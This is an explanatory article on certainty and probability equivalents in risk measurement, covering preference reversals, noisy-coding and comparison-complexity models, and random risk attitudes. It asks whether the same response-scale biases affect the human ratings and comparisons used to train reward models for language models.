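# Certainty equivalents, probability equivalents and the human feedback used to train reward models

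## Certainty equivalents, probability equivalents and human feedback: the basic ideas

A certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money that a person finds exactly as good as a given gamble. A probability equivalent is the chance of winning a fixed prize that the person finds exactly as good as a given sure amount, or as another gamble. Economists and psychologists use both to measure how much people value risky options and how averse to risk they are. The choice of method should not matter in principle, but the two often disagree, and some economists now suspect that the disagreement comes from the measurement rather than from people's preferences. People judge value imprecisely, and an imprecise judgement may lead to different results when it is expressed in dollars than when it is expressed as a probability.

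Companies that build AI systems have a similar measurement problem. They ask people to score or compare a language model's responses, and use those judgements to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then use these scores to train the language model further. If the way a question is asked distorts what people report about a gamble, it could also distort what they report about a model's response.

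### Two ways to value a lottery

In economics, a lottery is any option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. A lottery that pays $30 with probability 0.6, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value (the average payment over many plays) of 0.6 × $30 = $18. Many people would swap it for much less than $18 in cash. Expected utility theory explains this by giving each amount x a utility u(x) and assuming that people rank lotteries by average utility, not average money. If utility rises more slowly as money grows, the first $15 adds more utility than the next $15, so people would accept less than $18 in place of the lottery.

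Suppose a lottery pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, and set the utility of nothing at zero. Its certainty equivalent c is the amount that satisfies

u(c) = p · u(x).

The probability equivalent q of a sure amount y, measured against the same prize x, satisfies

q · u(x) = u(y).

If utility equals the square root of money, the lottery of $30 with probability 0.6 has an expected utility of 0.6 × √30, or about 3.29. Squaring that expected utility gives the equally good sure amount, $10.80, so this person would give up as much as $7.20 of expected value to avoid the risk. Conversely, the chance of $30 that is exactly as good as a sure $10.80 is √10.80 ÷ √30 = √0.36 = 0.6, which is the lottery's original probability.

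Stable, noise-free preferences must give matching answers whatever the person's attitude to risk, even if their utility function is not a square root or they do not maximize expected utility. A person who finds $10.80 as good as a 0.6 chance of $30, and also as good as a 0.7 chance of $30, would have to be indifferent between the two chances. Nobody who has consistent tastes and likes money is indifferent between a smaller and a larger chance of the same prize. When the answers fail to match, changing the shape of the utility function cannot explain the mismatch, so it has to come from noise, the procedure, or preferences that shift with the question.

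Unlike a certainty equivalent, a probability equivalent can be read directly as a utility, an advantage that Healy (2020) explains to experimenters in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*. Expected utility theory lets us choose the zero and the unit of utility, much as we can choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we set the utility of $0 at 0 and that of the $30 prize at 1, the probability equivalent of any amount in between is its utility. With square-root preferences, a sure $7.50 has a probability equivalent of 0.5, so the step from nothing to $7.50 is worth as much as the step from $7.50 to $30. This information is cardinal because it gives the relative size of differences, whereas ordinal information would give only the order, here that $30 is preferred to $7.50 and $7.50 to nothing. The cardinal reading requires expected utility theory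 to hold, though Healy regards the probability equivalent as a meaningful measure of value even when the theory fails.

Both methods are valuations. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for any task in which a person states a number that makes two options equally good. In a choice task, by contrast, the person just picks one of two options. The number in a valuation need not be a sure amount. In one of the paper's examples, the person states the chance of $20 that is as good as a 0.6 chance of $30; someone with square-root utility would say about 0.73. For all of these tasks, the experimenter has to pick the response scale, meaning the units and range in which people answer.

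### Price lists and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure

Simply asking people what a lottery is worth to them gives them no reason to think hard, and people who imagine selling it may overstate the price out of habit. Experimenters therefore make people's payments depend on their answers.

A price list is a table of choices. Every row offers the lottery on the left and a sure amount on the right, and the sure amount rises from row to row, say from $1 to $30. A person with a certainty equivalent of $10.80 chooses the lottery in each row up to $10 and the money from $11 onwards, so the row where they switch shows their valuation to within a dollar. To find a probability equivalent, the experimenter keeps a sure $10.80 on the left and offers a chance of $30 on the right, which rises from 1% to 100% down the table. When the table is complete, the experimenter draws one row at random and pays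 out whatever the person chose in it.

A person does best by answering every row honestly, because an answer matters only if its row is drawn, and a false answer would then give them the option they like less.

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, published in 1964, is more like an auction. The person owns the lottery and states the lowest price at which they would sell it. The experimenter then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the experimenter buys the lottery at the offered price; otherwise, the person keeps the lottery and plays it. Suppose the lottery is worth $10.80 to its owner. Asking $14 would make them refuse an offer of $12 and forgo a gain of $1.20, while asking $8 would make them accept an offer of $9 and lose $1.80. The stated price determines whether the sale happens but not the amount paid, so the owner does best by stating what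 the lottery is worth to them.

Healy points out that this procedure is equivalent to a price list. To value a cheeseburger, an experimenter could ask a participant 2,000 questions, each offering a choice between the cheeseburger and an amount of money, from one cent to $20 in one-cent steps. To save time, the participant states only the amount at which they would switch from the cheeseburger to the money, and the experimenter fills in the other answers. Drawing a row of the list at random takes the place of the random offer.

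The argument for honesty assumes what economists call monotonicity, which means that nobody prefers a random payment to an alternative that is at least as good whichever row is drawn and better for some rows. This assumption is weaker than expected utility, but it becomes more demanding when the rows themselves contain lotteries, as they must in the study of risk. Chance then enters twice, in the draw of the row and in the lottery inside it. For people who combine the two stages and care only about the overall odds, monotonicity implies expected utility.

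A more practical weakness is that the incentive is small. Close to the switching point, the two options in a row are nearly equally good, so a mistake there costs little. Suppose the owner of the $10.80 lottery faces offers spread evenly between $0 and $30. Overstating the price by $2 does harm only if the offer falls between the true price and the stated one. That happens one time in fifteen, and the average loss is then $1, so the expected cost of the error is about seven cents. These procedures give a person who knows what the lottery is worth a reason to report it, but they give a person who is unsure much less reason to work it out.

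### Probability weighting and preference reversals

People's certainty equivalents tend to be above the expected value for a small chance of a large gain and below it for a large chance of a gain. The tendency reverses for losses, so people pay more than the expected loss to escape a small chance of disaster but gamble to avoid a loss that is nearly certain. Economists call this the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes, and it is consistent with the fact that the same household may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

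Analysts usually describe this pattern with probability weighting, which replaces the probability p with a decision weight w(p), calculated from the valuation as w(p) = u(c) ÷ u(x). If utility is proportional to money, someone who prices a 5% chance of $100 at $10 and a 95% chance at $80 gives the small chance a weight of 0.10, which is too high, and the large chance a weight of 0.80, which is too low.

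The inference assumes that the stated prices accurately report what each gamble is worth to the person. An unsure person whose answers drifted towards the middle of the money scale would also price the 5% chance too high and the 95% chance too low, and so would seem to weight probabilities even if they didn't. Several recent models, known as noisy coding models, build on that possibility. They draw on psychophysics, which studies how the magnitude of a stimulus, such as the weight of an object or the brightness of a light, relates to the magnitude that people perceive and report. Researchers in that field treat each report as an imprecise estimate that can depend on the other stimuli in the series and the available answers as well as on the stimulus itself.

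Doubts about valuations are older than these models. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. One pair looked like this:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely small prize | 0.99 to win $4 | lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Unlikely large prize | 0.33 to win $16 | lose $2 | $3.94 |

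The participants, 173 male undergraduates, first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets singly and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the likely small prize about half the time. Yet 127 of them (73%) later put a higher price on the unlikely large prize every time they had chosen the likely small one. The opposite reversal, choosing the large prize but putting a higher price on the small one, was rare, and 144 of the 173 never made it.

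Carelessness would produce errors in both directions, so it does not explain the lopsidedness. Indifference does not explain it either, since people who reversed had reported preferences as strong as those of people who stayed consistent. The trouble lay mainly in the prices for unlikely large prizes, which averaged $3.56 above expected value. Prices for likely small prizes averaged only 7 cents below it.

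These first bets were imaginary. In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, with a roulette wheel generating the offers, and had three chances to consider each choice and each price. Reversals in the expected direction still made up 32% of the responses, against 5% in the opposite direction. The sample was small, but the gap was large, and payment had not removed the effect.

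Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people pricing a bet start from the amount to be won and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, whereas a choice between two bets offers no such starting point. On this account, naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar payoffs. Their earlier work had found that probabilities mostly determine both choices and ratings of attractiveness, while payoffs dominate bids, so a rating need not behave like a price even though both are numbers.

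Economists took notice of preference reversals when Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics" and still found the reversals. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe two interpretations that have competed since. Many psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences to measure and instead construct them in each situation, while a newer group of economists holds that stable preferences exist but that valuations, choices or both measure them badly. O'Donoghue and colleagues add that when answers are noisy, even stable preferences can produce different proportions in a choice task and a valuation task, so a mismatch alone does not show which interpretation is right.

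### From feedback to a reward model

The AI procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write many new responses and the reward model score each one, and they adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. People see only a small part of what the language model writes in training, and the reward model scores the rest in their place.

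The judgements come in several formats. A rating is a score for one response on a fixed scale, typically from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat program collect ratings on a two-point scale. A comparison asks which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and a graded comparison also asks by how much. Designers disagree about the scale for graded comparisons. Lambert shows a five-point version with a tie in the middle and an eight-point version, from early work at the AI company Anthropic, which has an even number of points and so doesn't allow ties. In a ranking, the annotator orders more than two responses. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

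The dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) contains two of the formats for the same responses. Annotators rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then compared the pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The researchers left out a tie option so that annotators would have to choose, and let them decline only when neither response was valid.

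A comparison of responses is a form of direct choice. A rating is like a valuation in that the person must produce a number, but a rating of 4 does not equate the response with anything else. Someone who states a certainty equivalent of $10.80 for a gamble is claiming that the sum and the gamble are equally good, and an experimenter can check the claim by offering both. None of these feedback formats includes a payment rule, such as the random row of a price list, that gives people a financial reason to answer truthfully.

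To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response i has a reward r(i), and that the probability of an annotator preferring i to j is

P(i preferred to j) = e^r(i) ÷ (e^r(i) + e^r(j)) = σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Put differently, the log-odds of the preference equal the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for utility.

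Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair it lowers the loss

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model already scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

Each comparison is ordinal, but the fitted rewards are cardinal, with the size of the gap between two rewards determined by how often annotators disagree. If annotators prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the fitted gap is about 1. If they prefer it every time, that pair sets no upper limit on the gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In practice, annotators label most pairs only a few times, so the reward model has to pool information across similar responses.

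Developers have tried to use graded comparisons, which seem to supply the missing sizes directly. Meta trained Llama 2's reward model with a margin m inside the loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), to encourage a wider gap where annotators reported a stronger preference. For example, a response rated 5 paired with one rated 2 would get a margin of 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues instead multiply the ordinary loss by m, so that strong preferences count for more but don't determine how wide the gap must be. According to Lambert, neither approach has become standard, and the most common practice is to discard the grades and keep only which response won.

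Ratings allow a simpler method. The model predicts the score s that annotators gave to response y to prompt x, and training minimises the squared error

L = (r(x, y) − s)².

If three annotators give a response 3, 4 and 5, the prediction with the smallest total error is their mean, 4. The reward is therefore in the units of the rating scale, and it reflects any habit the annotators share in using that scale. If they are all reluctant to give a 5, a model that fits their scores will rarely predict one. A shift that affects two responses equally remains in the reward here, whereas it would cancel out in the Bradley–Terry loss.

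Training now depends less on human feedback than it did. AI models produce a large share of the comparisons and scores, often from the same instructions that human annotators would get. In the edition of 29 November 2026, Lambert puts the price of a single human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of a label from a leading AI model at under a cent. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers can reward correctness without using preferences. For tasks that are harder to check, they increasingly write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and have an AI model mark the response against it.

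Developers still use human labels, though. Lambert reports that much of the industry still regards them as a major technical advantage, and cites research in which the best results came from sending the difficult cases to people and the rest to AI models. Nobody outside the companies knows the proportions of human and AI labels in the newest systems. The response scale still matters with AI labels, because a developer who asks an AI model for a score from 1 to 5 has also chosen a scale.

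Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI labels are low in noise and high in bias. If that is right, a developer can deal with the human noise by filtering and collecting more labels. The critique of certainty equivalents gives reason to doubt this. According to that critique, noise in a person's judgement can become bias when the judgement is expressed on a response scale, and collecting more answers will not average that bias away. Does the same thing happen when an annotator rates a response 4 out of 5, or marks it as slightly better than another, and does the reward model then learn the distortion along with the preference?

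## Formal models of why valuations are pulled towards the middle of the scale

When people allow for noise in their impressions of value, their valuations become biased. Suppose someone has to value a series of gambles, most of them worth about $20, and gets a vague impression that the next one is worth $5. Because most gambles in the series are worth more than that, the impression is more likely to be too low than too high, so the person should report a value above $5. Using experience in this way makes the typical error smaller, but it also makes people overvalue the worst gambles and undervalue the best ones.

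### One bias, two apparent preferences

As an illustration, suppose that a person's answers follow the rule

report = 0.7 × true value + 0.3 × midpoint of the scale.

A risk-neutral person values a gamble at its expected value, so a 10% chance of a $100 prize is worth $10 to them. If their answer puts a weight of 0.7 on that value and 0.3 on the midpoint of the money scale, $50, they report 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $50 = $22. An economist who takes $22 as the person's true valuation will conclude that they treat a 10% chance like a 22% chance, which is the familiar overweighting of small chances.

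The economist then asks what chance of $100 is as good as a sure $10. The true answer is 10% and the midpoint of the probability scale is 50%, so the person reports 22%. At face value, this person wants a 22% chance of the prize before giving up $10, and so treats a 22% chance like a 10% chance. That looks like underweighting a small chance. The same thing happens in mirror image near the top of the scale:

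| Question | True answer | Report | Apparent treatment of chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent of a 10% chance of $100 | $10 | $22 | 10% treated like 22% |
| Certainty equivalent of a 90% chance of $100 | $90 | $78 | 90% treated like 78% |
| Probability equivalent of a sure $10 | 10% | 22% | 22% treated like 10% |
| Probability equivalent of a sure $90 | 90% | 78% | 78% treated like 90% |

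The economist finds two opposite distortions, even though this person does not distort probabilities. The answers are also inconsistent, because the person prices a 10% chance at $22 but would ask for a 30.4% chance in exchange for a sure $22.

The rule is too crude at the ends of the scale, where it prices no chance of winning at $15 and a certain $100 at $85. It also leaves open what sets the weight of 0.7, and whether answers are pulled towards the middle of the scale or towards a value the person has in mind.

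### Noisy coding: the bid as a best guess

One explanation comes from models of noisy coding, in which people work from an imprecise mental copy of the numbers they see. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2018) first applied the idea to direct choices, and argued that caution about small gambles could be a perceptual bias rather than a preference. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) extended it to dollar valuations. The person in the model only wants to have as much money as possible on average, so noise has to explain every departure from expected value.

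The person looks at a lottery that pays X with probability p. Their impression of the prize is a random draw r_x from a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of X:

r_x ~ N(log X, ν_x²),

where ν_x measures the noise. The logarithm makes $100 as hard to tell from $110 as $10 is from $11. Psychologists call this Weber's law, and know it best from judgements of physical quantities such as the number of dots in a display. Khaw and colleagues cite evidence that it also holds for prices, since people who try to recall what goods cost make similar percentage errors for cheap and expensive ones.

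The impression of the probability is a draw centred on the log-odds:

r_p ~ N(log(p ÷ (1 − p)), ν_z²).

On this scale, 5% and 10% are 0.75 apart, but 40% and 45% are only 0.20 apart, so people should find it easier to tell small probabilities apart than ones near 50%.

The person also has a prior, a sense of which prizes and probabilities are common in the experiment. Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine a prior with a noisy impression. For the prize it yields

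estimate of X = exp[(1 − γ)μ + γ r_x], with γ = σ_x² ÷ (σ_x² + ν_x²),

where μ is the logarithm of the average prize and σ_x measures how much log prizes vary. The weight γ does the work of the 0.7 in the illustration. With no noise it is 1 and the person relies on the impression alone. As the noise grows it falls towards 0, and the estimate moves towards the average prize. If the average prize is $12.60 and γ is 0.7, a person whose impressions happen to be accurate will still treat a prize of $22.20 as about $18.70, and one of $5.55 as about $7.10.

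The estimate of the probability leans towards the prior in the same way, so it is typically above p when p is small and below p when p is large. If the person could then state an amount without error, the best bid C would be the expected value given both impressions:

C = E[pX | r_p, r_x].

Khaw and colleagues add a third source of noise, because the person also has to judge which dollar amount matches their sense of what the lottery is worth. With that included, the person aims for a log bid of

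f = log E[p | r_p] + (1 − γ)μ + γ r_x − (3/2)ν_c²,

and the log of the bid they make scatters around f with variance ν_c². The last term lowers every bid by a fixed percentage, because an error of a given percentage costs more dollars on a high bid than on a low one.

Averaging over many trials gives a simple relation between the size of the prize and willingness to pay, or WTP:

average of log(WTP ÷ expected value) = α + β log X, with β = −(1 − γ).

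The intercept α and the slope β depend on the probability but not on the prize. Since γ lies between 0 and 1, the slope lies between −1 and 0, so bids rise less than proportionally with the prize. With γ at 0.7, a prize four times as large attracts a bid only about 2.6 times as large. Economists call this a stake effect. It should be strongest when the chance of winning is small, because Khaw and colleagues also assume that precision takes effort, and an unlikely prize is not worth much effort.

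### The experiment

To test the model, Khaw and colleagues had 28 students at Columbia University bid for lotteries by moving a slider. There were five prizes, from $5.55 to $22.20, and eleven probabilities, from 5% to 95%. Half of the lotteries involved losses instead of gains, and students bid to avoid them. Each student saw each of their lotteries eight times, mixed in with the others, because the model relates the bias in a person's bids to how much those bids vary. Most experiments present each lottery only once. One randomly drawn trial counted for real money under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure.

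Bids showed the usual fourfold pattern. For gains, they were mostly above expected value at probabilities of 10% or less and below it at 30% or more, and for losses the attitudes to risk were reversed. In all 22 combinations of probability and sign, the ratio of bid to expected value fell, or at least did not rise, as the stakes grew. At a probability of 20%, people appeared risk-seeking for small gains and risk-averse for larger ones. Bids for the same lottery varied between showings, most of all at small probabilities, where the stake effects were also largest.

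With three noise parameters, the model fitted the bids better than any of five versions of prospect theory, the standard theory that combines probability weighting with a curved value for money. The Bayes factor, which measures how strongly data support one model over another, was above 17 billion against the best of the five. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it compares particular formulas fitted to the median behaviour of 28 people. The evidence for the log-linear relation is weaker still, because the largest prize was only four times the smallest, and the statistical description that best balanced fit against simplicity had no stake effect at probabilities of 30% and above.

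Comparing the sources of noise is more informative. Leaving out noise about probabilities worsened the model's fit the most. Leaving out noise about the response scale also worsened it greatly, while leaving out noise about prizes had a much smaller effect. A version in which people calculate the expected value exactly but remember it imprecisely also failed. Students who completed 640 trials gave noisier answers than those who completed 400, possibly because they were tired, but the two groups also saw different sets of lotteries.

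### Why stakes should matter more in dollar valuations than in direct choices

In their earlier experiment on direct choices, Khaw and colleagues had found that the size of the stakes had no effect. How often people chose a lottery over a sure amount depended only on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. They attribute the difference to what the person has to interpret in each task.

In a direct choice, the experimenter names the sure amount, say $8. The person's impression of that amount is also noisy, so they correct it towards the sure amounts that usually come up. They are then correcting both sides of the comparison towards familiar values. If the experimenter doubles the prize and the sure amount together, the two corrections can cancel and the choice stays the same. Someone setting a slider has no offer to interpret. They can choose any amount, and the fact that one feels right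 doesn't show whether they are reading the scale too high or too low. They therefore make no correction on the money side, and nothing offsets the correction on the lottery side.

Let C_bid be the typical bid for a lottery and C_choice the sure amount at which the same person would be indifferent in direct choices. The model then implies

log C_bid = (1 − γ_c)μ_c + γ_c log C_choice − (3/2)ν_c²,

where μ_c is the logarithm of the average sure amount on offer and γ_c is the weight the person gives to their impression of an offer. The slopes of the two stake effects obey

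β_bid = γ_c β_choice − (1 − γ_c).

If direct choices show no stake effect and γ_c is 0.8, the slope for bids is −0.2, and doubling the prize raises the bid by only 74%. Under the same equation, bids exceed C_choice for lotteries worth little compared with the usual sure amounts. That would explain why long shots are overvalued more often in certainty equivalents than in direct choices.

Khaw and colleagues find that bias in direct choices cancels exactly in this model only under particular assumptions. Otherwise, they expect stakes to affect direct choices too, though less strongly.

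### Hard comparisons: the model of Shubatt and Yang

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, a paper they revised in October 2026, put the noise somewhere else. The person in their model may read every number perfectly and still not know which of two options is better, because the options differ in several ways at once. How easy it is to compare options x and y depends on

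|v(x) − v(y)| ÷ d(x, y),

the difference in their values divided by the distance between their features. To find the distance between two lotteries, line up the outcomes of each from worst to best and add up the gaps in utility between them, weighted by probability.

A 0.6 chance of $30 is worth $18 to a risk-neutral person, $3 more than a sure $15. The lottery pays $15 less than the sure amount in the worst 40% of cases and $15 more in the best 60%, so the distance between the options is $15 and the ratio of the value difference to the distance is 0.2. A 0.5 chance of $30 is also worth $15. When the two lotteries' outcomes are matched from worst to best, they differ in only a tenth of cases, where the first pays $30 and the second pays nothing. The distance is therefore $3 and the ratio is 1, the highest possible. The value difference is still $3, but the first lottery is obviously better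 because it offers a larger chance of the same prize.

In a direct choice, the person gets a noisy signal of which option is better, but not by how much, and picks the option that the signal indicates. The probability of picking the better option is Φ(√τ), where τ is the ease of comparison, an increasing function of the ratio, and Φ turns a standard normal score into a probability. This probability is one half when the options are impossible to compare and rises as comparison gets easier. Direct choices are therefore noisy but unbiased, in the sense that errors never make the worse option the more likely choice. This result assumes that the person starts with no reason to favour either option, which Khaw and colleagues do not assume.

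In a price list, a person compares a lottery with many sure amounts. They know how the amounts rank against each other, since more money is better, and are unsure only where the lottery belongs among them. With n amounts there are n + 1 possible places. Someone who learns nothing from the comparisons regards every place as equally likely, so their average switching point is the middle one, (n + 2) ÷ 2. As the comparisons become easier, the switching point approaches the right place. Shubatt and Yang prove this for the case in which the lottery is equally hard to compare with every amount, and use simulations for realistic lotteries. In a single choice between two options, complete ignorance produces a coin flip, which favours neither option, but in a price list it biases the valuation towards the middle.

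This model also corrects the predictions at the ends of the scale. A 1% chance of $100 is close to nothing and a 99% chance is close to a sure $100, so both are easy to place among sure amounts, and the pull towards the centre fades. Between these extremes, the pull produces apparent probability weighting. If the person instead places a sure amount among chances of $100, the pull acts on the probability scale and the pattern reverses. The paper's own valuation experiments support this prediction.

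Preference reversals follow from the same mechanism. A 19% chance of $23.50 and a 94% chance of $4.75 have the same expected value, and a cautious person tends to choose the safer one. The safer lottery resembles a sure $4.75, so people price it fairly accurately. The long shot does not resemble any sure amount, so its price is pulled up towards the middle of the range from $0 to $23.50 and can exceed the price of the safer lottery. Lichtenstein and Slovic found this asymmetry in pricing errors.

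In the model, a valuation is more accurate when the option closely resembles the units of the answer, so probability equivalents are not generally the better method. For example, expressing value as a chance of winning $24 works well for a 19% chance of $23.50 but badly for a 94% chance of $4.75. Shubatt and Yang decline to recommend any one method, and point out that valuations can still rank options correctly if the distortion affects all the options alike.

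### Testing what makes a comparison hard

The model is useful only if the ratio predicts which comparisons people find difficult. Shubatt and Yang tested this on three kinds of direct choice. Participants in their new experiments chose between phone plans with up to four kinds of charge, or between payments at different dates. For lotteries, they used data from earlier studies, covering nearly 10,000 problems and more than a million decisions. Some problems appeared twice, and a person who chose differently the second time was counted as inconsistent.

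People were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently on problems with the greatest tradeoff complexity than on those with the least. Inconsistency rose from 16% to nearly 30% for lotteries and more than quadrupled from around 5% for phone plans. People also took longer on harder problems and were less sure of their choices.

People waver when two options are almost equally good, whether or not the options are complex, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the ratio from that of the value difference. They could do this best with the phone plans. Participants chose for an imaginary customer with known data use and earned more by picking the cheaper plan, so every problem had a right answer and an exact value difference. When the researchers held that difference constant, the ratio was still related to inconsistency. The control is weaker for lotteries, because they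 had to estimate the value differences. The repeated lottery problems also came immediately after one another, which probably helped people to stay consistent.

These results support the account of why comparisons are hard, but they do not test the pull to the centre, which concerns valuations. They also show that the size of a value difference is only one influence on how often people choose differently when they face the same comparison again. This matters for any method that infers the size of a preference from how often an option is chosen, including the Bradley–Terry model.

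### Where the middle is

*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) derives the average error in noisy judgments of probability and separates three effects. Near 0 or 1 there is room for error on only one side, so estimates move inwards. Estimates also move away from regions that people perceive more precisely and towards values that people have learned to expect.

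The pull away from the ends of the scale cannot by itself explain probability weighting, because it is strongest at 0 and 1, where people's actual distortions vanish. The observed pattern requires people to perceive probabilities most finely near 0 and 1, as they do under the log-odds coding of Khaw and colleagues. Tong and colleagues inferred this pattern of perception from three data sets, without assuming it in advance: 86 people judging the proportion of coloured dots in a display, 75 pricing gambles and 153 choosing between gambles.

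In a further experiment, 26 people estimated proportions of dots. The proportions clustered around two values, one below a half and one above it, and the estimates moved towards both. The participants learned this pattern within a session, while the way their precision varied across the scale stayed the same. Judgements can therefore be pulled towards whatever values a person has recently learned to expect, which need not be the midpoint of the scale.

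### Random risk attitudes: a rival explanation

In all of these models, each answer is biased in a particular direction. Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, obtains the same averages without this bias. He supposes that a person always obeys expected utility theory exactly, but that their attitude to risk changes from one occasion to the next.

Let the utility of an amount z be z^σ. A person with σ below 1 is cautious and one with σ above 1 likes risk. The certainty equivalent of a chance p of a prize is then p^(1/σ) times the prize. In Wilcox's example, σ is 0.5 two-thirds of the time and 2 one-third of the time, so it averages 1, which is risk neutrality. With a $100 prize, the person's answers are:

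| Chance of $100 | Answer when cautious (σ = 0.5) | Answer when risk-seeking (σ = 2) | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.25 | $22.36 | $7.62 |
| 95% | $90.25 | $97.47 | $92.66 |

On average, the person overprices the small chance and underprices the large one, even though they don't weight probabilities. This happens because their answers can move further in one direction than the other. A cautious mood can lower the price of a 5% chance by at most $5, while a bold mood raises it by $17. Near the top of the scale, prices can fall further than they can rise. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a curved function's values differs from the function's value at the average input.

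Wilcox shows that, for a suitable distribution of risk attitudes, average certainty equivalents exactly follow the formula exp(−b(−log p)^a), with a between 0 and 1, which economists widely use to describe probability weighting. We therefore cannot tell from averages alone whether a person distorts probabilities or merely has a changing attitude to risk.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Comparing average certainty equivalents with average probability equivalents will not distinguish a pull to the centre from random risk attitudes, because both can produce the same two opposite distortions. Wilcox's paper concerns certainty equivalents, but the same arithmetic works for probability equivalents. If σ is 0.5 or 2 with equal chance, the average certainty equivalents are $11.31 for the 5% chance and $93.86 for the 95% chance. The average probability equivalents are 16% for a sure $10 and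 88% for a sure $90.

Medians distinguish random risk attitudes from a pull to the centre better than means do. Under random risk attitudes, a person's median answer is the one they give with their median attitude, so their median certainty and probability equivalents must agree. A pull to the centre moves medians as well as means, so the median certainty and probability equivalents would still conflict.

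Khaw and colleagues averaged the logarithms of each person's bids, and their results are evidence against Wilcox's account as a full explanation. If a bid is p^(1/σ) times the prize, its logarithm is (1/σ) log p plus a constant. The students' bids for gains were too high at 10% and too low at 30%, but averaging over σ can only make bids too high at every probability or too low at every probability. With this utility function, varying risk attitudes also cannot produce stake effects.

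Wilcox proposes a test that uses the scatter of repeated answers. If only risk attitudes vary, and c is a certainty equivalent as a fraction of the prize, the standard deviation of −log c divided by its mean should be the same for a given person at every probability and every prize. Noise in using the response scale would make this ratio vary, most visibly at high probabilities, where the noise is larger relative to −log c. He also notes that many well-known violations of expected utility theory in direct choices remain violations when risk attitudes vary at random, so his account cannot be complete.

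People show much the same distortion in tasks that involve no risk, such as judging a proportion of dots. Khaw and colleagues also cite an experiment by the economist Ryan Oprea, who asked people to price a guaranteed fraction of a sum instead of a chance of the whole sum and found nearly the same pattern. If the participants understood that nothing was left to chance, changing risk attitudes cannot explain this result.

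Distinguishing between the two models of the pull itself requires different evidence. If answers are pulled towards the middle of the price list, as Shubatt and Yang hold, changing the list should change the answers even when the lotteries stay the same. If they are pulled towards the lotteries people have come to expect, the list should matter only to the extent that it changes those expectations.

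Better statistical methods will not replace such experiments. Wilcox simulated 1,000 people whose risk attitudes varied randomly and 1,000 whose attitudes were fixed but who made errors, then used four methods to estimate probability weights for both groups. Two common methods based on averages were accurate for the group with fixed attitudes but showed probability weighting that did not exist in the group with varying attitudes. A method based on medians was accurate only for the group with varying attitudes. The fourth and most flexible method showed false probability weighting in both groups.

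## Experiments that compare certainty equivalents with probability equivalents

The most direct way to compare the two methods is to use a person's answer to one question in the next question. Suppose someone says that a 50% chance of $200 is worth $80 to them. If the experimenter later asks what chance of $200 is as good as a sure $80, a consistent person must answer 50%, whatever their attitude to risk. Hershey and Schoemaker built a two-stage test on this idea in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985).

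They ran the test in four experiments, with both gains and losses and in both orders. All four produced serious inconsistencies. People generally looked more cautious when they stated probabilities. The person in the example might require a 60% chance of $200 before giving up the $80. The size of the gap depended on how cautious the first answer had been and on whether the question concerned gains or losses.

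Hershey and Schoemaker's preferred explanation for the pattern in their data was that people who have to state a probability may treat the sure amount as already theirs, and so see the lottery as a chance of losing it. Random errors can also produce a systematic bias, because an error in the first answer becomes part of the second question, but Hershey and Schoemaker showed that such errors could not produce this pattern. Anchoring resembles a pull to the centre, since it keeps answers too close to some starting value, but it could not explain the pattern by itself either.

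### The case for probability equivalents

The best argument for probability equivalents is that they agree better with what people choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants overpriced gambles with a small chance of a large prize, perhaps because naming a price in dollars drew their attention to the dollar amounts. If so, asking for a probability should produce fewer preference reversals. A fair test needs a payment rule like the one used for selling prices. *Incentive compatible elicitation procedures* (James, 2011) supplied one by adapting the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure to ask for a probability instead of a price.

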